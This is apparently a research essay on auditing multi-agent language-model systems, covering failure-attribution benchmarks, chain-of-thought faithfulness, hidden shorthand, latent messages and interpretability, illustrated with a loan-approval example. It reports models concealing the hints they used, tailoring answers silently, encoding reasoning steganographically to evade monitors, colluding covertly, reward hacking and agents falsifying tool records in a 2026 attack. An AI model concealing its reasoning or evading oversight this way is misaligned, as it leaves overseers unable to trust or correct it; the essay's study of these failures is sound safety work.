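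Failures are still much harder to locate in long logs. Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 45.8% of logs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. A loan application with fifty steps would fall in the longer group. An accuracy of 17.2% is far better than the 2% expected from guessing among fifty steps, but it would still send an auditor to the wrong step about five times out of six.

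The auditor might still get close to the right step. When given the whole log at once, GLM-5.2 was within one step of the right answer in 46.7% of logs and within three steps in 68.5%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random guess on a nine-step log falls within three steps 63% of the time. On a fifty-step log, a random guess is that close less than 14% of the time, so near misses would be more useful there.

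### Problems with the answer key

Some of the error may be in the labels. Three experts asked by In and colleagues marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. The experts often disagreed about what the system should have done. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept their starting with code.

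In and colleagues conclude that models had scored badly mainly because earlier benchmarks allowed only one answer. They scored models on how closely each model's ranking of suspicious steps matched the experts' votes, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the automatically generated logs and 0.44 on the hand-built ones. Random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. So models are better at finding the steps that cause failures than the 2025 scores suggested, though the longer logs are hard under either kind of scoring. I'm also cautious about the 16.2%, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked and might have agreed more often if asked only for the earliest decisive error.

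Researchers can avoid arguments over labels by creating the errors deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,326 failures made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. *ReCast* (2026) notes that the developers kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so the cause is known. Scores on such benchmarks are much higher. Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of *Who&When Pro*'s text logs. A model trained in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reached 63.3% on TracerTraj, the set of automatically labelled failures used in *AgenTracer*.

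But inserted errors can leave traces that natural ones don't. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step alone. It found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors from the agent's reasoning in two of the systems in *Who&When Pro*. In one of these, the text-game agent ALFAgent, the recorded reasoning nearly always stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on ALFAgent's labels found the error almost every time, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning.

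On a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural errors, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. An auditor of a real system mostly deals with natural failures, so results on Who&When are more relevant, despite its small size and disputed labels.

### Do models know more than they say?

Zheng and colleagues asked why models answer these questions badly. A model might be unable to detect the faulty step, or it might detect it internally but fail to name it.

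The researchers tested seven small open models with up to 7 billion parameters. As each model read a log, they recorded its internal numerical state at the end of every step. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of those numbers, to separate faulty steps from the others. On a new log, the probe scored each step, and the highest-scoring step was its answer.

The probes did much better than the models' own answers. On short logs, the best prompting method for each model found the exact step in 11% to 24% of cases, while the probes found it in 37% to 48%. On long logs, prompting found it in 4% to 18% of cases and the probes in 18% to 29%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap" and tried to close it with a method they call grafting. They looked for parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and parts that determine the answer, then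 fed the signal from the first into the second. This raised step accuracy above the best prompting method for every model, to between 22% and 38% on short logs.

I find the word "knows" too strong. Zheng and colleagues trained the probes on labelled failures from the same benchmark, whereas the models had to answer without that training. A probe could learn that errors tend to come at certain positions, or after certain kinds of step, without detecting any mistake. They report no guessing baseline to help rule this out. There is reason to worry, because a classifier that Xu and Gao had given only each turn's role, position, length and formatting picked the labelled turn in 63.1% of 320 natural failures from another benchmark.

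The study also provides little evidence about the best models, whose internal states outsiders usually can't inspect. Zheng and colleagues suggest that making models bigger is not enough to solve the problem, but the leading models they tested found the step in 25% to 39% of long logs when simply asked, compared with 0% to 11% for the small models. The best of the leading models beat every probe on both short and long logs.

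If the gap is real, the logs contain more usable evidence than the scores suggest, and the reader is missing some of it. Even so, an auditor could not cite a probe's output as proof in a report, because someone else would still have to look at the step and see what was wrong with it.

### Failures without a single faulty step

The definition of the decisive step works best when one agent makes one clear mistake, but many failures don't fit that pattern. In 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues published *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure based on more than 1,600 runs. These cover flaws in the system's design, breakdowns in coordination between agents, and poor checking of the work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarises the finding as showing that poor design and poor coordination do as much harm as mistakes by an individual model.

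A failure caused by a design flaw may have no faulty step. If the researcher was following its instructions when it relied on the credit report, a reader who has to name a step will probably still blame the researcher.

Coordination failures are even harder to trace, because the problem may lie in how two steps fit together. The researcher might find the bank statement but not mention it because the planner asked only about the credit report. Either a better question or a more helpful reply would prevent the failure. Under the definition, the planner's question is the cause because it came earlier, but only if a narrow question counts as an error. In the earlier misunderstanding between the human resources and IT agents, a reader might not find any wrong step to correct.

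When a failure has several causes, the definition may not identify any decisive step. Suppose the researcher reports a debt ratio of 43% when the true figure is 35%, and the planner wrongly applies a limit of 30% instead of 40%. The lender still refuses the loan if someone corrects only the researcher, because 35% is above 30%, or only the planner, because 43% is above 40%. No single correction changes the outcome, so R(t) is 0 at every step and no step is decisive. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) treats multi-cause failures as a separate type for this kind of evaluation, alongside single mistakes and mistakes that spread from step to step.

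Cemri and colleagues found that coordination failures are common, but they classified whole runs and so did not measure how often a reader can locate these failures. Future studies could usefully report step accuracy separately for each kind of failure. If readers did much worse on coordination failures than on ordinary mistakes in logs of similar length, that would be good evidence for the opacity view.

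Using one agent removes misunderstandings between agents, but it doesn't remove design flaws or multiple mistakes. Single agents also have characteristic failures. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes a study of 120 single-agent runs, which found that some agents reasoned incoherently, ignored the results of their tools, or repeated the same action in a loop.

### Would a single agent's transcript be easier?

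The low scores show that multi-agent logs are hard to use. They aren't a reason to use one agent instead, because a single agent's fifty-step transcript might be just as hard to use.

The closest thing to a comparison is a remark in the appendix of *CoEvo-RSI*. The paper tested only the multi-agent text logs in *Who&When Pro* and left out the single-agent ones because attribution on those is "nearly saturated", meaning that readers already get almost all of them right. If true, this would favour single agents, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

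Errors in the single-agent logs may be easy to find because of how the developers inserted them. *Who&When Pro* has 6,257 text logs, and *CoEvo-RSI* counts 1,750 of them as multi-agent, which leaves 4,507 single-agent logs. Xu and Gao could find the error from one step's reasoning in two systems, ALFAgent and smolagents, which supply 3,587 logs. Both appear to be single-agent systems, because Deng and colleagues measure agent accuracy only on multi-agent systems and exclude these two. If so, about 80% of the single-agent logs come from these two systems.

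Some single-agent logs are also difficult. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the error in only 56% to 59% of ALFAgent's 30-step runs. Leading models scored lower, at 25% to 39%, on the long logs in Who&When, which average about the same length. But ALFAgent's errors were inserted into text games, while Who&When's occurred naturally in web research, so the difference can't be attributed to the number of agents. Other single-agent benchmarks are also hard to compare. *DCFA* warns against comparing results directly with AgentErrorBench, which has different goals and defines the problem differently.

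A matched comparison of one agent with a team, as proposed earlier, would face problems that existing benchmarks avoid. Agent accuracy is useless for this comparison, because a reader with only one agent to choose from always names the right one. Step accuracy is fairer, but if the team takes 60 steps and the single agent takes 30, the single agent's reader has half as many places to look. It would also help to report how long readers take to find the fault.

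The two systems will also often fail on different tasks. If the team fails only on the hardest ones, its faults may be harder to find for reasons unrelated to the number of agents. Comparing only the tasks on which both fail would help, but it would mean discarding many runs.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* found that full execution traces can make failure attribution substantially more accurate, so a fair comparison would have to give the reader equally full records from the multi-agent system and the single model.

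## Do the messages state what the agents acted on?

An auditor who finds the faulty step still has to decide whether to believe the text recorded there. Agents' messages seem fairly good evidence of the facts and decisions they pass on, but much weaker evidence of the agents' reasons. Much of the research behind that judgement tested models working alone, so it applies only indirectly to messages between agents.

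A readable log can mislead in four ways, which might look like this at the lender:

- A message omits something that mattered. The researcher opens the bank statement, can't reconcile it with the credit report, and reports 43% without mentioning the conflict.
- A message gives a reason that wasn't the real one. The checker says it agreed to the refusal because of the debt ratio, but what actually swayed it was the planner's remark that "this looks like a refusal".
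- A message uses shorthand that only the agents follow. The researcher writes "43 c2 no-s" and the planner acts on it correctly, but nobody at the lender knows what "c2" stands for.
- A message carries a concealed meaning. The researcher's report reads like an ordinary summary, but it also tells the checker to approve the loan whatever the figures are.

Shorthand at least alerts the reader to a problem. In the other cases the log reads normally.

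### Hints that models used without mentioning them

Researchers often test whether a chain of thought is faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. The score is the share of switched answers for which the chain of thought does so.

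Anthropic researchers ran an influential version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily an honest one. When training that rewarded correct results made a model rely more on hints, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

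Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these runs ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 don't apply to every model. Training methods and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The overall rate also depended on who did the scoring, differing by up to 12.9 percentage points across the three ways Young classified the same runs.

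Whether an agent discloses an influence may also depend on the kind of influence. Young describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1, while solving logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This would be a problem for an auditor, because an agent may treat a convenient shortcut as a helpful hint and not report it. For example, the researcher agent might rely on last year's file for the same applicant and never mention it.

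All these hints came with the question, whereas an agent in a team gets much of its information from tools and other agents. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters. The researchers asked 15 models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and included evidence of the user's preferences, such as being conservative. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

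They then looked for answers that took the user's side without any statement in the chain of thought that the model had decided to tailor its answer. Let F be the share of answers that follow the preference and V the share of those in which the model records the decision. The share that follow it silently is

F × (1 − V).

If half of all answers follow the preference and the model records the decision in 80% of those, 10% of all answers follow the preference without a record of the decision. If the model records the decision in only 40%, the figure is 30%.

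All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the same text came through a tool than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tool and user in only seven models, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by no more than 7 points in any model. Gema and colleagues also asked other models to detect the tailoring. Reading the chain of thought detectably helped one of these, GPT-5.6 Luna, only when the preference had come from the user.

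I think these results probably overstate how much influence went unrecorded. Each question had two sides, and answers matched the user's side only 43% to 58% of the time, about what chance would produce if every answer picked a side. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model took a firm position without the cue, but some of the remaining matches may be coincidences. The gap between routes could also arise partly because information from tools influenced the models' answers less.

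None of the cues came from another agent. But when one agent starts another through a tool call, the second agent's report comes back as a tool result, so it reaches the first agent by a similar route. If the finding also applies to these reports, an agent's own account will tend to leave out the influence of other agents, which is what an auditor of a multi-agent system most needs to know.

Agents' stated decisions are a more reliable guide to their actions than their stated reasons. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had agents play poker in a simulator that calculated a reference action for every decision. The agents mostly did what they announced, but their announced decisions didn't always follow from their reasoning. In about a third of its interpretable errors, Anthropic's small model Haiku estimated the inputs correctly and restated the right rule, then drew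 a conclusion that contradicted it. Haiku was too cautious in 99.5% of the cases where it misapplied its own rule. When Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically, these errors fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

In the same way, the lender's checker might restate the 40% limit, calculate a ratio of 39% and recommend refusal anyway. Its message would report the recommendation accurately, but a reader who saw only the message would assume the ratio was over the limit. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents can store such justifications in memory and pass them on. The next agent might then treat "over the limit" as a fact.

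### What the receiving agent needs

There is a good argument that messages should be more informative than private reasoning. Only the model that wrote a chain of thought depends on it, and that model can also use everything else in its context. An agent that receives a message may have no other information. If the researcher agent leaves out the debts, the planner agent can't calculate the ratio, and developers will notice that the system makes bad decisions. Private reasoning can be vague, or wrong about what caused the model's decision, without producing errors that developers would notice.

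Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested what receivers need, using small artificial tasks with known correct answers. In one, the first agent knows which connector a customer ordered and the second knows which connector the supplier delivered. If there are two equally likely types, either agent working alone should put the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen. Exchanging these estimates would be honest but would not help them, while exchanging the connector types would show them whether the order and delivery match.

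Chu and Shen express the loss mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer, U all the evidence that the agents hold privately, S what they share, and P their honest probability estimates. The information lost by sending estimates in place of evidence is

Δ = I(Y; U | S, P),

which is how much the evidence would still reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already had the estimates. In the connector example, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69 in natural units, which is all the uncertainty there was. In a harder version that also covered capacity and temperature, a formula that combined the agents' estimates got 44 of 60 cases right. A model that received the underlying facts got all 60.

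So the argument is right that an agent receiving a message often needs facts, and that a team will do worse if its messages leave those facts out. An auditor can also learn more from "the credit report lists repayments of 1,290 dollars" than from "I am 80% sure this is a refusal".

But an auditor needs information that the receiving agent doesn't. The checker needs only the ratio to apply the 40% rule, so the system can run smoothly for months without any message giving the date of the credit report or the reason the researcher preferred it to the bank statement.

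The sender may also not know what the receiver needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual with an entry for each code. When the second agent had to send entries without knowing the code, within a limit of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), the team got 74 of 100 cases right. When the first agent sent the code before the second replied, the team got all 100 right. This somewhat supports reading exchanges of questions and answers, since the question shows what the receiver was looking for. But the exchange is a poor record if the question is poor, as when the planner asks only about the credit report.

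A correct result doesn't prove that the messages contained what the team needed. The model Gemma left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, but the team still got 35 answers right. Each answer had only two possible values, so a team that got the 18 exchanges with the code right and guessed on the other 32 would average 34 correct answers. Many real decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, also have two outcomes, so developers who look only at results may be slow to notice that the agents' messages leave out necessary information.

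Receivers can also misuse a complete message. In the largest version of the manual task, Qwen 27B received all 1,024 entries and the code but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. With more room to reason, it got all 25. An auditor therefore can't conclude that an agent used the right entry just because the agent received it.

These experiments can't measure how often agents send false facts, because the agents only chose which facts to send and a program copied the values. They also don't test whether agents give their real reasons. The nearest evidence on reasons comes from Young, who compared models' private reasoning with the answers they wrote for the user. A keyword search found that the models acknowledged a hint they had been given in about 87.5% of cases in their reasoning, but in only about 28.6% in their answers.

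Young suggests that models recognise the influence of hints and suppress it in their answers. I'm less sure, because answers are usually short, and a person who asks a multiple-choice question may not want to know how the model chose. Messages between agents are also short, and the receiver usually wants the result. So writing for another reader seems to make text more useful for the next task, but no more likely to disclose what influenced the model.

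A better test would be to plant hints in a multi-agent system and count how often senders acknowledge them in the chain of thought and in the message. In half the runs, the receiver would need to know how far to trust the sender's conclusion. If senders disclosed hints much more often in those runs, the argument from usefulness would apply to reasons as well as facts, and developers could make logs more informative by giving receivers a need to ask for the sender's reasons.

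Auditors can check claims about actions without relying on the agents' honesty. A digital signature proves which agent sent a message, but *PCM* (2026) points out that a lying agent can sign its own lie. The paper proposes a system called Proof-Carrying Messages, which routes tool calls through a separate signing service that the agents can't control, so a receiver can check claims against signed records. If the checker writes that it opened the bank statement, for example, the receiver can look for that call in the records. The records can't verify claims about reasons, or tool results reported by the agent's own process.

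### Shorthand and concealed meanings

People may not be able to understand a message even though the receiving agent must. Chu and Shen compressed their manuals into hexadecimal code, in which one character represents four yes-or-no entries. Manuals of up to 64 entries then fitted within 64 tokens, along with the error code, and Qwen 27B got all 50 sampled cases right without any exchange of questions. A person would see a string of letters and digits. The researchers could decode it because they designed the code, but an auditor would need to know the order of the entries, which isn't in the message.

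Short messages cost less and take up less of the receiver's context, so developers and agents both have reasons to prefer them. The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 used shorthand and falsified some of their tool records. An auditor can test a guess about what a shorthand term means by checking whether it predicts what receivers did next, or by replacing the term with plain words and rerunning the step. Both tests get harder if the agents change how they use the term during a run.

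Steganographic messages pose a different problem because they hide a second meaning that a reader has no reason to look for. Researchers have shown in experiments that language models can produce them. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in a chain of thought in a form that human monitors can't interpret. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies suggesting that such behaviour can appear when researchers elicit it or when training pressure favours it.

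These experiments show that models can conceal information, but not whether agents in ordinary use do so, or how often. Counting cases outside the laboratory wouldn't give a reliable figure either, because investigators can count only the messages they detect.

Li and colleagues consider covert collusion hard to detect from individual agents alone and favour auditing communication across the whole group. If concealed messages were rare, though, even a good detector could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one message in 10,000 has a concealed meaning, and a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of ordinary messages. In a log of a million messages, it would flag 90 of the 100 concealed ones and 9,999 ordinary ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

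An auditor who already suspects a particular message can do better by having another model reword it without changing its ordinary meaning, then rerunning the receiver with the new version. If the receiver behaves differently over many reruns, something other than the ordinary meaning probably affected it. That could be harmless sensitivity to wording, so the result would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove collusion.

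Agents can also mislead without using a code or saying anything false. Li and colleagues give the example of Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the wolves among them. One wolf truthfully accuses another, and the villagers eliminate the accused player and then trust the accuser. Checking the accusation would only confirm it, because the deception is in the accuser's purpose, which is to gain the villagers' trust. That purpose might appear in the accuser's chain of thought, which is one reason to keep private reasoning even though it isn't always faithful.

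### Messages made of numbers

Some researchers are trying to replace the text agents send each other with internal numerical states, an approach called latent communication. The sender may pass on averages over many possible tokens, the numbers inside one of the model's layers, or the cache a model keeps so that it doesn't have to process earlier text again. The aim is to preserve information that is lost when a model writes, because it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and discards the rest. Often, researchers also want to reduce costs.

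This leaves an auditor with no readable record of the messages between agents. The lender could store everything the researcher sent to the planner and have only long lists of numbers, with no sentence containing "43%". The auditor could still read the agents' final answers, their tool calls and any reasoning they wrote in text.

If nobody can read the messages, an investigator can at least ask whether they made any difference. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, describe a causal audit that does this by changing what the receiver gets while keeping everything else the same. They compared four conditions:

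- The receiver gets the sender's message about the current problem.
- It gets the sender's message about a different problem from the same test, of about the same length.
- It gets a message about the current problem that it generated itself, with the same amount of computation.
- It gets no message.

Let A be the receiver's accuracy in each condition. The total effect of adding the sender's message splits exactly into two parts:

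A(current) − A(none) = [A(other) − A(none)] + [A(current) − A(other)].

The first bracketed part remains even when the message is about the wrong problem, and could come from the extra computation or the format of the input. The second bracketed part depends on the content of the right message.

Zhang and Emu used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH-500). The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

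| Model and test | Total effect of the message | Effect that remains with a message about another problem | Effect of the current problem's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school problems | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, school problems | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition problems | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition problems | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On school problems, the content of the messages helped the smaller model, but receiving any message at all harmed it slightly more, so it showed no overall gain. On competition problems, the larger model gained 10 points, and about four-fifths of that gain remained when the message was about a different problem. Someone who saw only the improvement would have wrongly concluded that the second agent was supplying useful information about the task.

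The samples were small. The larger model attempted 40 competition problems once each, so a single problem is worth 2.5 points, and the 1.88-point effect of content could easily be zero. On those problems, the sender's message beat the receiver's own by 10 points but beat the sender's message about a different problem by only 1.88. The receiver therefore did worse with its own message about the right problem than with the sender's message about the wrong one, which is hard to explain. I'd want to see this result repeated before giving it much weight.

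Receivers can depend on latent content when they have no other source for it. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports experiments on models that write by repeatedly refining a whole passage instead of producing one token at a time. In a synthetic task, the first agent had to tell the second which entry to look up and get a code back before answering. Replacing the latent messages with ones from other examples lowered accuracy by 61.5 to 65.8 points. On science questions where each agent held one of two relevant facts, the loss was 30.7 to 37.2 points. The receivers in Zhang and Emu's study could attempt their mathematics problems alone, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results.

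These swaps show whether a message mattered, but not what it contained. An auditor also needs a working copy of the system and the original messages, so a company that uses latent communication would have to save both.

The same method would be useful for ordinary text, because a message log records what an agent received but not whether the agent acted on it. An auditor could replace the researcher's report with one on a different applicant. If the planner's decision stayed the same across many reruns and many applicants, the planner was probably basing it on something else, even if the exchange looked sensible.

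### Reading the model's internal activity

Auditors can use interpretability tools to check what agents write by examining activations, the numbers a model computes as it works. The need for this check may be growing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that some of the most useful methods for monitoring AI systems could degrade. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is concerned that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. He reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

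Lindsey also says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work with more immediate safety uses because fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now bases monitors in production on tools that do this translation. It also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, where it often matters what a model was "thinking" when it acted. But Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main defence.

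*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate activations into text. The method uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in writing, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the original.

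They used this method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a separate benchmark, automated investigators had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those that could use the method did better than those that couldn't.

Training rewards the descriptions for accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward them for being truthful or readable, so a description may contain details that help the second copy rebuild the activation but mislead a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, such as changing the prompt and seeing whether behaviour changed. An auditor would have to do the same before using a description as evidence that the researcher had noticed the bank statement.

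An investigator with a narrower question can use a probe like those described earlier for finding faulty steps. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, is accompanied by a clear internal signal that probes can detect at scale. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A probe finds only what it was trained to find, so it is better for monitoring known problems than for explaining a new one.

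The volume of interpretability data is another difficulty. Sparse autoencoders, a common interpretability tool, break activations down into features that people can often label, such as "arithmetic" or "uncertainty". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or wording. A preliminary experiment in that report averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation before breaking them down into features. If a turn has 500 tokens and 50 features are active at each, this reduces 25,000 feature activations to 50. In one test, a model had wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The ordinary method mostly picked out features about digits and arithmetic, while averaging picked out features related to wrong answers in number puzzles. But averaging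 loses detail. A judge model picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time from the averaged features, compared with 95% from the ordinary ones.

These methods examine one model at a time, but an investigator could apply them to each agent in turn. If the agents all run on the same model, one trained translator could work for all of them. Examining the agents this way might reveal things that the messages don't show. In the earlier misunderstanding over "new starter confirmed", descriptions of the two agents' activations might show that one was representing a signed contract and the other a completed identity check.

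I still expect this to be harder than studying a single agent. Investigators have to work out which agents to compare and at which moments, and a tool that is sometimes wrong will produce more false leads as the number of agents grows. If the agents come from several developers, investigators would also need access to several companies' models. A convincing demonstration would use team failures with known causes and test whether investigators who could read activations identified more of those causes than investigators who had only complete transcripts.

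Investigators also depend on what the company kept. Saving activations takes a lot of storage. If a layer produces 8,000 numbers for each token and each number takes two bytes, that layer alone needs about 4,000 times as much as the text. The usual alternative is to save the exact transcript and run it through the same model again to recompute the activations. This works only while the model remains available, and if the agents exchange latent messages, the company must have saved those too.

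In the July 2026 attack, the investigators didn't have that option. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the 91-page report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, never contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. Even access might not have been enough. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Henry quotes, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

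## What message logs leave out, and whether fuller records help

Even a truthful message can depend on information that the log doesn't contain. Fuller records include some of this information and make failures easier to trace. But in the main experiment on the subject, a reader with the inputs and outputs of every step still missed the decisive step about 70% of the time.

### What else the agents acted on

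In the loan example, the log contains the researcher's figure of 43% and the planner's draft refusal, but much that it leaves out may also have shaped the result.

The planner's context held more than the researcher's message. It may have included documents from a search tool, and the scaffolding may have cut or summarised older material to save space. If the summary left out an instruction to compare every credit report with a bank statement, the planner didn't have that instruction when it wrote the draft. The log still contains the instruction, so a reader would think the planner had ignored it.

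Tools also read and change files and databases, and a log may record a file's name but not its contents. Background processes, such as a nightly job that refreshes credit reports or a program that an agent started and left running, can change the same files without sending a message.

Ordinary code often decides which agent acts next and what that agent receives. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* notes that the CaptainAgent logs in the Who&When benchmark omit how the system scheduled its speakers. If the lender's code skips the checker for loans under 1,000 dollars, the log for one of those loans contains no check and no reason for skipping it.

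The model matters too, because its supplier may replace it with a new version and it normally picks each token partly at random. Finally, records expire, so if the supplier deletes stored requests after 30 days and the applicant complains after 60, the lender has only what it saved itself.

A single agent can have all these gaps, but handoffs make most of them larger.

| Missing information | With one agent | What a handoff can add |
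|---|---|---|
| Full context | Retrieved or shortened material may go unrecorded | Another context to store, and another chance for a fact to drop out |
| Files and databases | A file may change after the agent reads it | The writer and the reader may see different versions |
| Background processes | A job may change the agent's files | A job that one agent started may affect another agent that doesn't know about it |
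| Routing code | Mostly retries and limits on the run | A decision about who acts next and what they receive |
| Model version and sampling | One model to identify | Possibly another model with its own settings |
| Deleted records | One set of records may expire | Possibly another company with its own deletion date |

Handoffs also require auditors to match records. Surapani and colleagues point out that existing audit rules are written for one application and one transaction, whereas an auditor of a multi-agent system has to match logs across agents, clocks and organisations. If two agents' clocks differ by two seconds, an auditor can't tell from the timestamps whether one agent read a file just before or just after the other changed it. Handoffs can also lose the identifier that links them to the original request. If each handoff has a 95% chance of keeping it, the identifier survives a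 chain of ten only about 60% of the time.

### "Use the file I saved"

Suppose the researcher doesn't put the figures in its message. At 10:00 it saves a file that lists monthly repayments of 1,290 dollars, then writes to the planner, "use the file I saved". The planner opens the file at 10:05 and drafts a refusal. At 10:20 a scheduled job receives an updated credit report that no longer lists the car loan and changes the repayments in the file to 1,050 dollars.

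A month later the applicant complains. The auditor opens the file, calculates a ratio of 35% and finds a refusal that seems to break the lender's own rule. The obvious conclusion is that the planner made a mistake, but it correctly applied the rule to the figures it had. With only the message log and today's file, the auditor can't answer several questions:

- Which figures did the planner use?
- Did the researcher save the wrong figures, or did the planner misread the right ones?
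- Did the checker open the file before or after it changed?
- Who or what changed the file, and was it a routine update or an attempt to hide an error?

The answer to the third question affects how much the checker's approval can be trusted. If the checker opened the file at 10:15, it confirmed the planner's arithmetic, but if it opened the file at 10:25, it approved a refusal that the file contradicted.

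The lender could have stored a hash of the file, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. A different hash today would prove that the file had changed, but it wouldn't bring back the old figures. To see those, the auditor needs a saved copy of each version or the text that the planner's tool returned at 10:05.

A single agent could also reopen a file after something else had changed it. Its transcript would normally contain both what it wrote and what it later read, as would a team's complete transcripts. Most of the problem therefore comes from keeping only the messages. The scheduled job is harder to deal with because it isn't an agent and has no transcript in either case.

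### Why a rerun may not reproduce the decision

An auditor without the original inputs might run the system again. In this example, the planner would now read 1,050 dollars and approve the loan. Restoring the old file would help, but the agents might still behave differently.

Developers can reduce the randomness in a model's output by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable next token. However, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one prompt sent 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. Mahale's *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) adds that the answers matched for 102 tokens and then diverged. The cause was the load on the server, which processes many customers' requests in batches. The batch size slightly alters the arithmetic, which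 can change the model's choice between two almost equally probable tokens. With software that removed the effect of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

An early difference between runs matters more for agents because each step feeds into the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of the model Qwen3-32B in a simple coding agent. At the normal temperature, half of the pairs of runs had diverged by the ninth token. Even at temperature zero, half had diverged by the 32nd. Tool results can also vary, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some leading models may not let users set the temperature.

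Tight control makes runs much easier to repeat. *ContractBench* (2026) used a simulated clock, fixed the random elements and named exact model versions. Of 733 combinations of model and task, 86.6% were consistent over three runs. It appears to have compared scores, so some runs may have reached the same score by different routes. *Causal Agent Replay* found that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, replays exactly. Few companies run their agents that way. A multi-agent system needs these controls for every model it uses, and if its agents work at the same time, their messages may arrive in a different order from one run to the next.

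Reruns can also point to the wrong cause. Mahale shows this with an artificial system of four steps. The first and third steps have no effect. The second picks one of two documents at random, and the fourth follows that document 90% of the time. The document and the final action each have a value of 0 or 1, and the result is the average of the two. In the original run both values were 1, so the result was 1.

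If an auditor changes the useless first step and reruns everything after it, the system picks a new document at random and the average result falls to 0.5. Changing the document directly also gives an average of 0.5, so the useless step looks as important as the decisive one.

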